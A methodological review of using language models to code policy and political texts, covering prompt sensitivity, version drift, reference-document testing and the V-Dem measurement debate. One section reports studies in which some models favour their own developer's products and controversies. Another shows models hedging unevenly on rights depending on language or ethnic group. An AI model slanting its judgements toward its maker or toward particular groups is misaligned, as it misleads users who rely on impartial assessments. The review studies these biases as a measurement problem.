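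That drift supports the researchers' main conclusion, since coders who became milder can't explain why scores look harsher. But the experiment covers only one decade and one team. The Political Terror Scale has had the same five broad levels since it began, so its coders may be more consistent than those on a project that revises its guidelines, as CIRIGHTS does. The researchers left out reports from the 1980s because they feared that references to the Cold War would reveal the date. Even the 2005 reports were sometimes recognisable, since a report on Syria without a civil war could not be about 2015. The results were similar when the researchers excluded countries at the worst grade, where such clues were most likely.

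A third of the individual grades changed even though the average barely did. The project says that in an ordinary year, coders disagree enough to send fewer than 5% of reports to another round. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the experiment added redaction and a gap of ten years, but they suggest that agreement within one year's team overstates how well a different team would reproduce the scores. The changes mostly cancel out in a world average, but not in the score for a single country, or for a single company in a scorecard.

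To claim that there was no drift, a researcher has to decide in advance the largest shift that would be harmless, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. This is called equivalence testing. This experiment would have failed the test if the limit had been 0.1 of a grade.

### Running the same model again

Repeat-coding experiments are much easier to run with language models than with human coders, because a model carries over nothing from an earlier run unless the researcher leaves the earlier answer in the conversation. In the simplest version, the researcher changes nothing between runs.

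*Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) compares human codes with those from ten runs of each combination of model and prompt on the same material from software developers' communities. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, kappa ranged from 0.363 to 0.468. By common rules of thumb, the lower figure is "fair" agreement and the higher one "moderate", so a researcher who ran it once could have reported either. Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat varied about half as much.

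Averaging repeated runs removes most of this noise, but not a bias that every run shares. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences between repeated runs made up about 8% of the variation in scores, while differences in how severe the models were made up about 17%. Averaging gave stable scores that were still too harsh or too lenient. Much of the noise came from the temperature setting of 0.7. At a temperature of 0, the noise shrank considerably, and one model gave identical scores every time.

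Even at a temperature of 0, the probabilities behind an answer can vary between runs. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o an identical prompt 100 times, asking which of two business models was better. The probability it assigned to the first ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, which the researchers attribute to hardware and rounding. The answer would not change, because the first option was always more likely. But the same variation could flip the code for a borderline document with a probability near 0.5, such as a policy that "supports the aims of" a declaration.

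### Rewording the prompt and reordering the codebook

Two researchers with the same codebook will rarely write the same prompt, and the difference in wording can affect the results more than rerunning a single prompt does. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and the same categories, set the temperature to 0, and had two models sort 500 questions by the type of answer expected, such as a person, a number or a place. Depending on the wording, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81%, and that of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 39% to 76%. GPT-4o mini did worst with a chatty prompt that began "If someone asks the following question". Wording made much less difference on a second task, rating the truth of political statements.

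As a remedy, Liu also tried asking the question in ten wordings and taking the most common answer. This cut the spread in agreement by 90% and raised accuracy by about nine points, at ten times the cost. Both models were small and are now old, so the exact ranges probably don't describe current systems. The remedy is still an inexpensive precaution for a project with a few hundred documents.

The role that a prompt assigns can matter even more. Camuffo and colleagues told a model to judge the same two business models as an investor, a founder or an environmental activist, and the founder's and the activist's answers differed by 85 percentage points. They tested only one pair of texts, and a new role arguably changes the question, so the size of the effect shouldn't be generalised. Still, a project that tells its model to act as "a human rights advocate" should expect different codes from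 one that asks for "a corporate lawyer". The study also found that naming a famous investor as a backer of one business model, rather than an unknown one, raised its chance of being chosen by 12 or 13 points. Company names could affect policy scores in a similar way, which is a reason to remove them before coding, as the 2016 experiment did with dates.

The order of categories should make no difference to a coder who understands the codebook. Halterman and Keith test models for this, partly because the test doesn't require knowing the correct codes. The researcher presents the categories in the original order, then reversed, then shuffled, and counts the codes that change. All four models they tested were sensitive to the order. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in political event coding, reversing the codebook's order changed 25.5% of the codes with a short codebook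 and 21.2% with a fuller one, averaged across four models.

Accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625 with the fuller codebook, even though more than a fifth of the codes changed. The errors had mostly moved to different texts. In the Political Terror Scale experiment, the average likewise held steady while a third of the grades changed. A project that checks only its overall accuracy will miss such changes, even though the companies affected will notice that their scores are different.

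Yes-or-no indicators leave less room for order effects than a long list of categories, but only if the model answers them one at a time. When a prompt asks for 30 indicators at once, their order can still matter, and the answers can influence each other. Sunkavalli found that models' scores for separate aspects of an essay tended to follow a shared general impression, and that scoring each aspect in its own call roughly halved this effect in the cheaper models. With AI policies, a model might likewise code a remedy procedure as present when it isn't, because the document is full of warm language about human dignity.

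In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found that models disagree with each other mostly on texts that careful human coders also disagree on, and that clarifying a vague codebook improved agreement. Unstable codes can therefore be a sign that a coding rule is unclear.

### Replacing the model

Providers now replace models within months, and a new version can act like a new coder with a different standard. Three studies from 2026 held the texts fixed and changed only the version:

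| Change of model | Texts | What happened to the scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | 183 research papers | Share rated acceptable fell by 52 points | Guo |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 research papers | Share rated acceptable fell by 53 points | Guo |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 977 essays | 133 points harsher, out of 1,000 | Sunkavalli |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 977 essays | 19 points harsher | Sunkavalli |
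| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 977 essays | 125 points more lenient | Sunkavalli |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 220 research proposals | More lenient by a third of a standard deviation | Zhang and Yang |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 300 research proposals | 93% of proposals got the same score | Zhang and Yang |

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had language models accept or reject papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. When the same version judged about two dozen papers again, between one and five verdicts changed. A new version changed most of the verdicts, all in the same direction. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't close the gap. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions ranked the papers similarly (a correlation of 0.73), but their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points.

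Guo then tested finding faults separately from judging them. Each version wrote a critique, a program removed all scores and recommendations, and each version rated both sets of critiques without seeing the papers. Averaged over the two versions' ratings, the newer version's critiques lowered the acceptance share by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. After the critiques were rewritten in neutral language, the newer Opus critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for the older ones, and another model found that the text supported most of the weaknesses in both sets. So part of the stricter standard comes from looking harder, which Fariss also gives as one reason that human rights monitors report more abuse. A newer model might likewise read an AI policy more closely and notice an exception clause that its predecessor missed.

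Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three pairs of open-weight models and found that newer versions are not always stricter, so a project cannot correct for an upgrade by assuming that they are. The new Qwen version was more lenient. The new Gemma version was stricter on specially chosen test proposals but not clearly so on the wider pool. The new Mistral version still wrote sensible, specific comments on each proposal but gave nearly every proposal the same score. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed with the version. Some of this turnover is noise, since a single version's top group also changes when it scores the pool twice, but the new version added 12 to 35 percentage points beyond that.

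All these tasks ask for an overall judgement of quality, where standards can shift more than they can when deciding whether a policy contains a particular promise. The shifts are probably smaller for explicit yes-or-no indicators, but they are unlikely to be zero, because someone still has to decide whether "aims to uphold" counts as a promise.

A model's coding standard can also change while its name stays the same. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of how compressing models affects their biases, used Gemini to label other models' answers. Between two rounds of labelling, Gemini moved 24 of 75 answers out of the "endorse" category, although the researchers had changed nothing. The likely cause was the command-line program they used to access Gemini, which had updated itself and was adding about 520 tokens before their prompt. The researchers then kept the program at one version, turned off automatic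 updates and rescored samples from both rounds on the same day.

### What a fixed open-weight model settles

A project can avoid changing models by storing a copy of an open-weight model, whose developers publish its weights, and using that copy for years. This protects the project from silent updates and withdrawals. In Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to one model after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. With a stored model, an outside critic can rerun the scoring, and a difference between the 2026 and 2030 scores can't come from new weights.

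Storing the model does not make it less sensitive to wording and category order, so the project also has to freeze the prompt, the codebook and the software. The stored model will also keep making the same mistakes, so its codes can be consistent but wrong.

A model that does not change also keeps applying the same standard after it becomes outdated. Classifiers trained on the reports of 1977–86 were perfectly consistent, but they became worse at reproducing human grades as later reports diverged from the ones they were trained on. A language model is far more flexible than a word-counting classifier, and a codebook can define new terms for it. But if a model finished training before the Council of Europe's convention existed, its only information about the convention comes from the codebook, and its judgments of what counts as a serious commitment will reflect its training data.

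Whether this is a fault depends on the research question, as it does for a fixed codebook. A project can run the stored model and a current one on the same documents and publish both series. The difference between them will show how much the scoring has changed.

### Testing a model with reference documents

For projects that do change models, the safeguard is to recode a fixed set of old documents, as the Political Terror Scale's coders did in 2016. *OLAF* (2025), a set of guidelines for software engineering research, recommends 50 to 100 items that at least two experts have coded with a kappa of 0.6 or more, and a new run whenever the model version, prompt or settings change. A version for policy documents could work like this:

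1. Draw documents at random from the archive, spread across years, sectors and types of author, and store the full text, since web pages change. Add extra documents that contain rare commitments and some that models or people have disagreed about.
2. Have at least two trained people code them independently and settle their differences. Keep these codes out of the prompt and off the web.
3. Run the current model on the set several times and record how many codes change between runs. This is the ordinary noise.
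4. Run the set again at every change to the model, prompt, codebook, settings or connecting software, and also on a regular schedule, because some changes come without notice. Store every answer in case the old model disappears.
5. For each indicator, compare the new codes with the old ones and with the human codes, and count the changes in each direction.
6. Apply a rule, written down beforehand, for what happens next.

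Suppose a project codes 200 policies for a commitment to remedy. Two runs of the old model differ on 4 policies. The new model differs from the old one on 18, changing 15 from "yes" to "no" and 3 from "no" to "yes". If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 3 would happen less than 1% of the time. The share of policies with a remedy commitment falls from 30% to 24%. If the project used the old model for documents up to 2025 and the new one from 2026, its chart would show a decline in remedy commitments even if no company had changed its policy.

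Zhang and Yang propose a decision rule for such tests that takes about 200 calls to the model. If the new model's scores no longer separate good items from bad, the project shouldn't use it. If the order of the items has changed by more than the usual noise, the project should rescore everything or keep the old model. If the scores have only shifted up or down together, the project can convert old scores to the new scale with a formula.

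The formula isn't available for yes-or-no codes. It would have to treat every old "yes" alike, but the new model keeps some of them and rejects others. Their sign of a broken model, more than half of the scores on one value, doesn't carry over either, because "no" is the correct answer for most policies on a rare commitment. Agreement with the human codes, especially on documents that do contain the commitment, is a better check. With those changes, the rule becomes:

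| Result on the reference documents | What to do |
|---|---|
| Old and new codes differ about as often as two runs of the old model, with no lean towards "yes" or "no" | Keep the archive and use the new model for new documents |
| They differ more often or lean one way, and the new model agrees with the human codes at least as well | Rescore the whole archive before comparing years |
| The new model agrees less well with the human codes | Keep the old model, or revise the prompt and repeat the test |

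In the example, the new model must either fail on agreement with the human codes or trigger a full rescore. Rescoring a few hundred policies costs so little that a project might do it at every change and use the reference documents only to decide whether the new model is good enough. The second row matters more for large archives and for projects that have already published scores, since companies will want to know why theirs changed.

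A small set of documents can pass this test even if the coding has drifted slightly, which is also why the 2016 experiment couldn't exclude a small drift. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays caught four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest took about 100. Those essays were scored out of 1,000, and a yes-or-no code carries much less information, so a policy project will usually need more documents. The project should report the smallest shift that its test could have detected.

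Hand-picked documents can also understate or overstate a shift. When Zhang and Yang moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the new model was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 test proposals and by 0.73 on the wider pool. For Gemma, the test proposals overstated the shift. If the result is close to the threshold, a larger random sample from the archive is worth the extra cost.

Memorisation of training data is a further problem, and it grows with each new model. In Guo's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 already-decided papers that it reported recognising, when about 5 acceptances were expected. A model could similarly have seen a company's published human rights score during training and reproduce it without applying the codebook. Adding a few new documents to the set every year while keeping the old ones makes this easier to spot, because a model that does well only on the old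 documents may have memorised them.

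## Factual indicators and expert judgement: what a text says and what a coder infers

Reference documents can show whether a model still agrees with trained human coders, but some human codes are much closer to facts than others. Two careful readers should always agree on whether a policy contains the words "we commit to provide remedy", but they may well disagree on whether the company is serious about the commitment. In 2024, researchers who measure democracy publicly debated this difference, and their arguments apply to any codebook that must specify how much a coder may infer from a text.

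### The dispute over democracy data

The argument was mostly about Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries on many indicators. Research assistants fill in the factual ones, such as the largest party's share of seats. Country experts, usually five to ten per question, answer the others, such as how free and fair an election was on a scale of 0 to 4. A statistical model combines the experts' answers and adjusts for some experts being harsher or more lenient than others.

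V-Dem's average democracy scores fell modestly in the decade to 2021, as did Freedom House's. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for the same decline in indicators that need little judgement. Their test for such an indicator is whether several qualified people with the same information would reach the same answer. They found little sign of a global decline:

- Governing parties lost elections about as often in 2020 as they had since about 2000.
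- Winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, shrunk.
- Leaders tried to evade term limits in 60 of 234 cases between 2000 and 2018, with no clear trend.
- The number of journalists in jail for their work had risen since the early 2000s, but the number murdered had fallen since about 2008.

An index that averages 12 factual indicators (it leaves out the journalists) was almost at its highest level ever in 2020.

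Little and Meng consider two explanations for the gap. Leaders may have moved to subtler methods that factual indicators miss, or the experts may have become stricter. News coverage of "democratic backsliding" multiplied in the 2010s, and an expert who keeps reading about Hungary may start to rate other countries lower. V-Dem's adjustment can't correct for a shift that all experts share, because it treats each expert's strictness as constant over time. The possibility that experts became stricter is close to Fariss's changing standard of accountability, and Little and Meng cite his model. Their best argument is that leaders undermine democracy mainly to stay in power, so if subtle methods were spreading and working, incumbents should be winning more often, and they aren't.

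Replying for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues argue that factual indicators contain hidden judgements. Three of the 12 indicators come from an election database. In that database's own checks, two coders agreed on 83% of cases on average, and on only 58% for the worst question. They also show that an indicator can be reliable but not valid, using the example of a rule that counts a country as democratic if its name contains "democratic". Every coder would apply the rule the same way, but it would classify North Korea as democratic.

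They also object that Little and Meng's index mostly covers elections, whereas elected leaders who concentrate power now tend to do it through the courts, the press and civil society. Some of its scales start too low to register such changes. On one seven-step scale of legislative competition, the first five steps all describe situations in which the opposition won no seats, so a democracy can deteriorate a long way before its score moves. The same fact, such as whether a country has term limits, can also mean opposite things. Rafael Correa abolished term limits in Ecuador to seek a third term, whereas Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey as part of centralising his authority.

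### Whether pessimism drives the ratings

Knutsen and colleagues also looked for signs in V-Dem's data that experts had grown more pessimistic. Growing pessimism should have lowered most countries' scores a little, but between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries clearly declined, 11 clearly improved and more than 100 did neither. Experts can also revise their old scores every year, but fewer than 1.4% of them had done so since 2019, and the revisions didn't lean towards harsher scores. This second test is weak because an expert who became stricter but left the old scores alone would produce the false decline that Little and Meng suspect.

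In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their answer to the critics, Little and Meng accept that their indicators are incomplete and that deciding which facts count as democracy is itself a judgement. They add that V-Dem's own codebook separates factual variables from expert-coded ones, so they find it odd that V-Dem's leaders call the distinction false. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) reaches a conclusion between the two positions. It uses observable facts to predict the experts' scores and still finds a decline, but a later and smaller one than some of the expert-based indices show.

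*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test. It surveyed 334 of V-Dem's experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. A random half answered a question about world democracy before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial increase), these experts gave their own country an average rating of 0.31, against 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. For comparison, the experts also rated the trend in their country's restaurants. Answering the question about world democracy first lowered that rating from 0.71 to 0.63, which is unlikely to be chance.

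The researchers, several of whom run V-Dem, conclude that experts can keep their general mood out of judgements about their own subject. But the 95% confidence interval for the effect on democracy ratings runs from −0.11 to 0.02, which does not rule out an effect as large as the one on restaurant ratings. One survey question is also a very weak influence compared with years of headlines. A separate analysis is more reassuring, since the experts' actual V-Dem scores followed their views of their own country more closely than their views of the world.

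Pessimism among experts is common, but nobody has shown that it produced the decline in the scores, or that the factual indicators would have caught the kind of decline that experts report. A policy codebook faces the same trade-off. Coding only explicit statements, like using factual indicators, is easy to check but can miss a good deal, while allowing inference captures more but lets the coder's own standards affect the score.

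### Two language models as democracy experts

In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) test whether language models can replace expert coders on V-Dem's own questions. They sort coding tasks by whether the coder receives the material to code and by how much interpretation the task needs. Finding the date of a protest in a news report is easy on both counts. Rating a country's democracy is hard on both, because V-Dem gives its experts no set material and many of its questions are open to interpretation. Coding an AI policy falls between the two, since the coder has the text but some indicators still need interpretation.

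The researchers gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B the exact wording of 53 V-Dem questions and their answer options, and asked them to score 171 countries for 2023. They supplied no documents about the countries, so the models had to answer from what they had learned in training. Because V-Dem published its 2023 scores after both models' training data ended, the models couldn't have memorised them. The exercise cost less than €150.

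| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean correlation with the experts** | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| **Average gap from the experts' scores** | 0.28 lower | 0.5 higher |
| **Direction of the gap** | Lower for about 80% of countries | Higher for 97% of countries |

Weidmann and colleagues call these gaps differences rather than errors, because nobody knows the true values. Both models nearly matched the experts on countries where the experts agreed with each other. The gaps grew as the experts disagreed more, with GPT-4o rating countries more harshly than the experts did and Llama rating them more generously.

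Averaging the two models' scores cut the gap to about 0.1, and it stayed small even for the difficult countries. This worked because one model happened to score higher than the human coders and the other lower. If both had scored too high, the average would have been too high as well, so a researcher has to measure each model's bias against human codes before relying on this method.

In El Salvador and Niger, two countries that the models rated badly, Weidmann and colleagues found gaps just as large on easily observed matters, such as whether the government had banned parties, as on vaguer ones. Vague questions therefore don't fully explain the gaps. A model with no text to check can apparently get facts wrong in the direction of its bias.

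Newer models have not done much better. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the exercise with three:

| Model | Mean correlation with the experts |
|---|---|
| JEV, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of answers | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, recalculated from the original data | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.50 |

Unlike GPT-4o, the three newer models were trained after V-Dem's 2023 scores became public, and Denney and DiGiuseppe warn that these models may partly be recalling them. All the models did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year, where a country's reputation is less help. GPT-6 Luna is a low-cost model, so the strongest current models might do better. A correlation also can't show whether a model scores countries too low or too high overall, since subtracting a point from every score would leave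 it unchanged.

When a policy-scoring project gives a model the text to code, the model doesn't have to remember the facts, but it still has to interpret them. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann propose splitting these two tasks. A model would collect background facts with references for each country and indicator, and V-Dem's experts would check the facts and then make the judgement.

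### Why leanings matter most in ambiguous texts

A simple model shows why a lean does most of its damage in doubtful cases. Suppose that the probability of a "yes" depends on the strength of the evidence in the text, e, and on the annotator's lean, b:

P(yes) = F(e + b)

F is the logistic function, as in Fariss's model. In this example, one annotator has no lean, the other leans towards "no" with b = −1, and e is 4 for a clear promise and 0.5 for a doubtful one.

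| Text | e | P(yes) with no lean | P(yes) with a lean of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We commit to respect human rights" | 4 | 98% | 95% |
| "We support the aims of the Universal Declaration" | 0.5 | 62% | 38% |

The lean is the same size in both rows, but it changes only the second code. Lowering the temperature won't help, because each model will then repeat its own answer. If most companies in a scorecard use wording like that in the second row, the results will depend heavily on the choice of model, even if every model codes clear promises perfectly.

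Requiring a quotation doesn't remove the problem either. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026), six language models coded how 60 other models respond when a user keeps pushing them to give in, and they had to support every code with a verbatim quotation. Kappa between the coding models and the human reference was 0.87 for whether the assistant had held its position and warned the user, but only 0.21 for whether it had held its position and explained, perhaps because almost any reply explains something.

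### What models accept and where they hedge

Models also differ in how they answer questions about rights themselves. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right in the Universal Declaration, such as free movement during a natural disaster. They translated the scenarios from English into seven other languages, gave them to 11 models and rated each answer from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it).

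The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on civil and political rights, such as free expression. They also accepted more limits in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The most extreme case was the old GPT-3.5, whose average rose from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. Telling a model to defend individual rights or government authority shifted its answers considerably, as did asking for a number instead of a paragraph. In a small comparison with four people on 20 scenarios, nine of the 11 models gave paragraph answers that differed significantly from the human ratings, and most of those nine accepted more limits than the people did.

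Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, tested whether models affirm the same right for different ethnic groups. They asked seven models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a group should have the right to return to its country, about 205 national and stateless ethnic groups. They counted an answer as hedging if it mentioned an opposing view, even briefly, unless it did so only to refute that view. In four of the seven models, hedging and failure to answer yes depended significantly on which group the question named. The group's identity mattered more than whether it was stateless, poor or in conflict. In one example, a model answered "yes" for one displaced minority but listed arguments for and against for another.

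Government texts may raise a similar difficulty. Chang, Weener and Chen (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, had four models rate world leaders and found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly.

All three studies measure a model's answers about rights or leaders, and a model whose answers favor one position on a right could still code a text about it accurately. But the findings suggest where coding errors might occur. A model whose answers readily allow limits on the right to work might treat "where economically feasible" as a reasonable detail in a promise on workers' rights, but treat a similar phrase as a loophole in one on free speech. A project that scores AI strategies in several languages could test whether language affects the results by coding each document in the original and in translation.

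### Whether a model favours its own developer

Some companies that write AI policies also make language models. There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether a model scores its own developer's human rights policy more generously, and the evidence from related tasks is mixed.

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how models treat controversies involving their own makers with how they treat those involving other companies. On its measure, 0 means no difference, and positive values mean partiality towards the model's own company:

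| Model | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 0.183 | 0.161 to 0.205 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.133 | 0.109 to 0.157 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.037 | 0.014 to 0.062 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.031 | 0.007 to 0.053 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.017 | −0.006 to 0.039 |

Scores differ widely between models, and versions from the same company also differ. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.048, about a third of V3.2's score.

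Other tests found less favouritism by models towards their own company. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked their own company's products about 0.2 places higher than benchmark results justified. In *The Quiet Bundling*, two coding agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, did not rate their own company's code more favourably. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models for the probability that language models will lead to human-level AI by 2035, and varied which company the question named. GPT-5.5's answer didn't change when the company was OpenAI, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when it was Google.

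A model that appears loyal to its developer may also be expressing an opinion that many models share. A reader who commented on *Value Leakage* pointed out that when a question named Anthropic, Gemini's answers showed most of the same shift as Claude's, although there is no obvious reason for Google's model to favour Anthropic. If every model gives one company's policy a high score, the policy may be good. Comparing the scores that a developer's own model and other developers' models give the same document would be more informative.

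Parikh used six models as coders, two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose assistants were among those under study. Parikh recalculated the results three times, leaving out one company's models each time, and every difference between the companies' assistants remained. A scorecard of AI developers could run a similar check by rescoring each company's documents without that company's model. Removing company names from the documents may not be enough, because product names and house style can still identify the author.

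### One passage under three rules

The passage from the imaginary company's AI policy shows how much the inference rule matters. The company writes that it supports the aims of the Universal Declaration, that it will assess the privacy risks of its AI systems "where appropriate" and that it wants everyone to benefit from what it builds. Suppose a codebook has four indicators worth one point each. The codes below come from applying the rules by hand, not from a model.

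| Does the company commit to... | Explicit statements only | Reasonable inference, generous coder | Reasonable inference, sceptical coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| respect human rights? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| assess its AI's effects on privacy? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| treat people equally? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| provide remedy? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1** | **3** | **0** |

Under an explicit-statement rule, a coder counts only promises that can be quoted from the text. "We will assess the privacy risks" is a promise, so it earns the point. Supporting the aims of a declaration doesn't earn it, because that is not a promise to respect the rights in the declaration, and neither does wanting everyone to benefit, which is a wish. Two coders should agree on all four codes, and so should two models. The AI Company Data Initiative, which scores what companies disclose about AI, uses a similar explicit-evidence rule.

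The rule gives full credit to a promise that the company could avoid keeping by deciding that an assessment is never appropriate, but none to a company that means what it writes and uses ordinary language. It also rewards companies for learning the accepted phrases, much as officials who know how researchers detect fraud can fake more convincing vote counts. The rule still depends on judgement, because whoever wrote the codebook had to decide that "where appropriate" doesn't cancel a promise, and the opposite decision would cut the total to 0. The advantage is that one person makes that decision once, in writing, where others can object to it.

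When the rule allows reasonable inference as well as explicit statements, a generous coder reasons that a company which supports the Declaration's aims accepts the rights in it, and that wanting everyone to benefit implies equal treatment. A sceptical coder reasons that none of these sentences obliges the company to do anything. Both readings are reasonable, yet their scores differ by three points on a four-point scale. This rule lets coders recognise sincere commitments in plain words and also identify empty ones, which the explicit rule doesn't. But the score then depends on the coder or, with an LLM annotator, on how generously the model tends to read. Replacing the model can change the score of every company with a vaguely worded policy at once.

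To record an overall impression, the coder reads the passage and gives it a single mark. A reader might choose 2 out of 4, since the passage names the most famous human rights document, mentions a real risk and sounds well meant. An experienced reader can notice things that no indicator covers, such as an escape clause in every sentence of a policy. But nobody can check the mark, because no part of it can be traced to a particular sentence. The missing commitment to remedy may not affect the mark at all, since readers tend to react to what is on the page. This format is also the most exposed to a model's general leaning, and it resembles the overall judgements of quality that shifted so much between model versions.

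A project can combine these rules by coding explicit statements first, with quotations, and then recording inferences in a separate column with a written reason for each. For this passage it would publish a 1 and, from the generous coder, a 3, and readers could see that two thirds of the higher score depends on interpretation. If models do the second step, the project can use several from different developers and send the passages on which they disagree to human readers. Similarly, V-Dem publishes an uncertainty range with each expert-coded score, and the range is usually wider where its experts disagree.

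## Language models compared with human coders on policy and political texts

Studies in which people and models code the same texts with the same codebook are a better guide to policy scoring than country ratings that models give from memory. Most of these texts are party manifestos, news reports, speeches and government plans. Many are long and carefully worded, which makes them hard to code, as it does AI policies.

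### How the comparison works

The researcher draws a sample of texts, has people code it independently, gives a model the same texts and codebook, and measures how well the codes match. The result may be a kappa or an alpha, which correct for chance, or an F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of the texts the model put in a category that belong there, with recall, the share of the texts that belong there that the model found:

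F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 of 200 AI policies contain a commitment to remedy. A model finds 16 of them and wrongly marks 24 others. It codes 172 policies (86%) correctly, but its precision is 40%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 0.53. Anyone relying on its codes would conclude that 20% of the policies commit to remedy, when 10% do.

One weakness of this design is that it has no answer key known to be correct. When a model's code differs from a person's, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text may support both readings. Nakamura and colleagues therefore ask whether a model agrees with human coders about as well as the coders agree with each other.

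A model may have seen the human codes during training, since many data sets are public. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) reduced this risk by using only data stored in password-protected archives or obtained directly from the original researchers.

Easy cases can inflate a model's average accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) found that the best low-cost models matched 97–99% of the reference labels on 1,000 short posts about academic research. Haman acknowledges that the test excludes borderline posts by design, because a post received a reference label only when three stronger models agreed on it. Clear cases can also dominate an ordinary sample. If a model codes 80 clear policies with 98% accuracy and 20 vague ones with 55%, its average is 89%, even though it does little better than a coin toss on the vague policies that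 people will argue about. *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (2026), a test of models on the Manifesto Project's codes for election manifestos, recommends reporting performance separately for each label and policy domain.

### Party positions and coalition agreements

Some of the best results come from Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*. They studied 235 party manifestos in 21 languages on six issues, such as taxes versus public spending. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote a short English summary of a manifesto's content on one issue. Each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, with and without worked examples, or returned "NA" if the summary gave no position. The researchers averaged the resulting 18 scores.

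They compared the averages with surveys in which country specialists had placed the same parties on the same issues. To estimate how high a correlation to expect, they repeatedly split one survey's experts into two random halves and correlated the halves' averages.

| Issue | Correlation between two halves of the experts | Correlation between models and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and spending | 0.88 | 0.87 |
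| Social and lifestyle issues | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Immigration | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| European integration | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Environment | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Decentralisation | 0.78 | 0.49 |

On the first five issues, the models did about as well as a second group of experts would have, though in the study's other run the figure for the environment was lower, at 0.76. The poor result for decentralisation is probably not a failure by the models. Almost every manifesto favours handing power to the regions, and the Manifesto Project's human coders also found hardly any sentences against it. The experts were rating the parties, and they knew which ones were not sincere about it. A project that scores commitments needs to measure what the text promises, so on this issue the models' scores suit it better than the experts' do. The experts' scores would be more useful for predicting conduct.

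No expert survey covers coalition agreements, so the researchers tested the estimates against a prediction from theory. A coalition's agreed policy should lie between the positions of its member parties, because otherwise every member would gain from moving it. Across 23 agreements and the six issues, the models' estimates met this condition 64% of the time, compared with 38% for estimates based on hand-coded sentences. The sample is small, and on decentralisation the hand-coded estimates did better (61% against 43%).

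The models also agreed closely with each other on four of the six issues, with alphas of 0.88 to 0.92, but less closely on the environment (0.74) and decentralisation (0.57). Benoit and colleagues contrast these figures with earlier experiments in which trained coders using the Manifesto Project's scheme typically scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The comparison favours the models, because those coders had the harder task of sorting text into a long list of categories rather than placing a summary on a seven-point scale.

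The researchers tested whether the models were recalling each party's reputation by removing party names from the summaries and having GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated 0.99 with the old ones. This makes recall unlikely at the scoring step, but it could still have affected the summaries, because the models that wrote them had read the full manifestos with party names.

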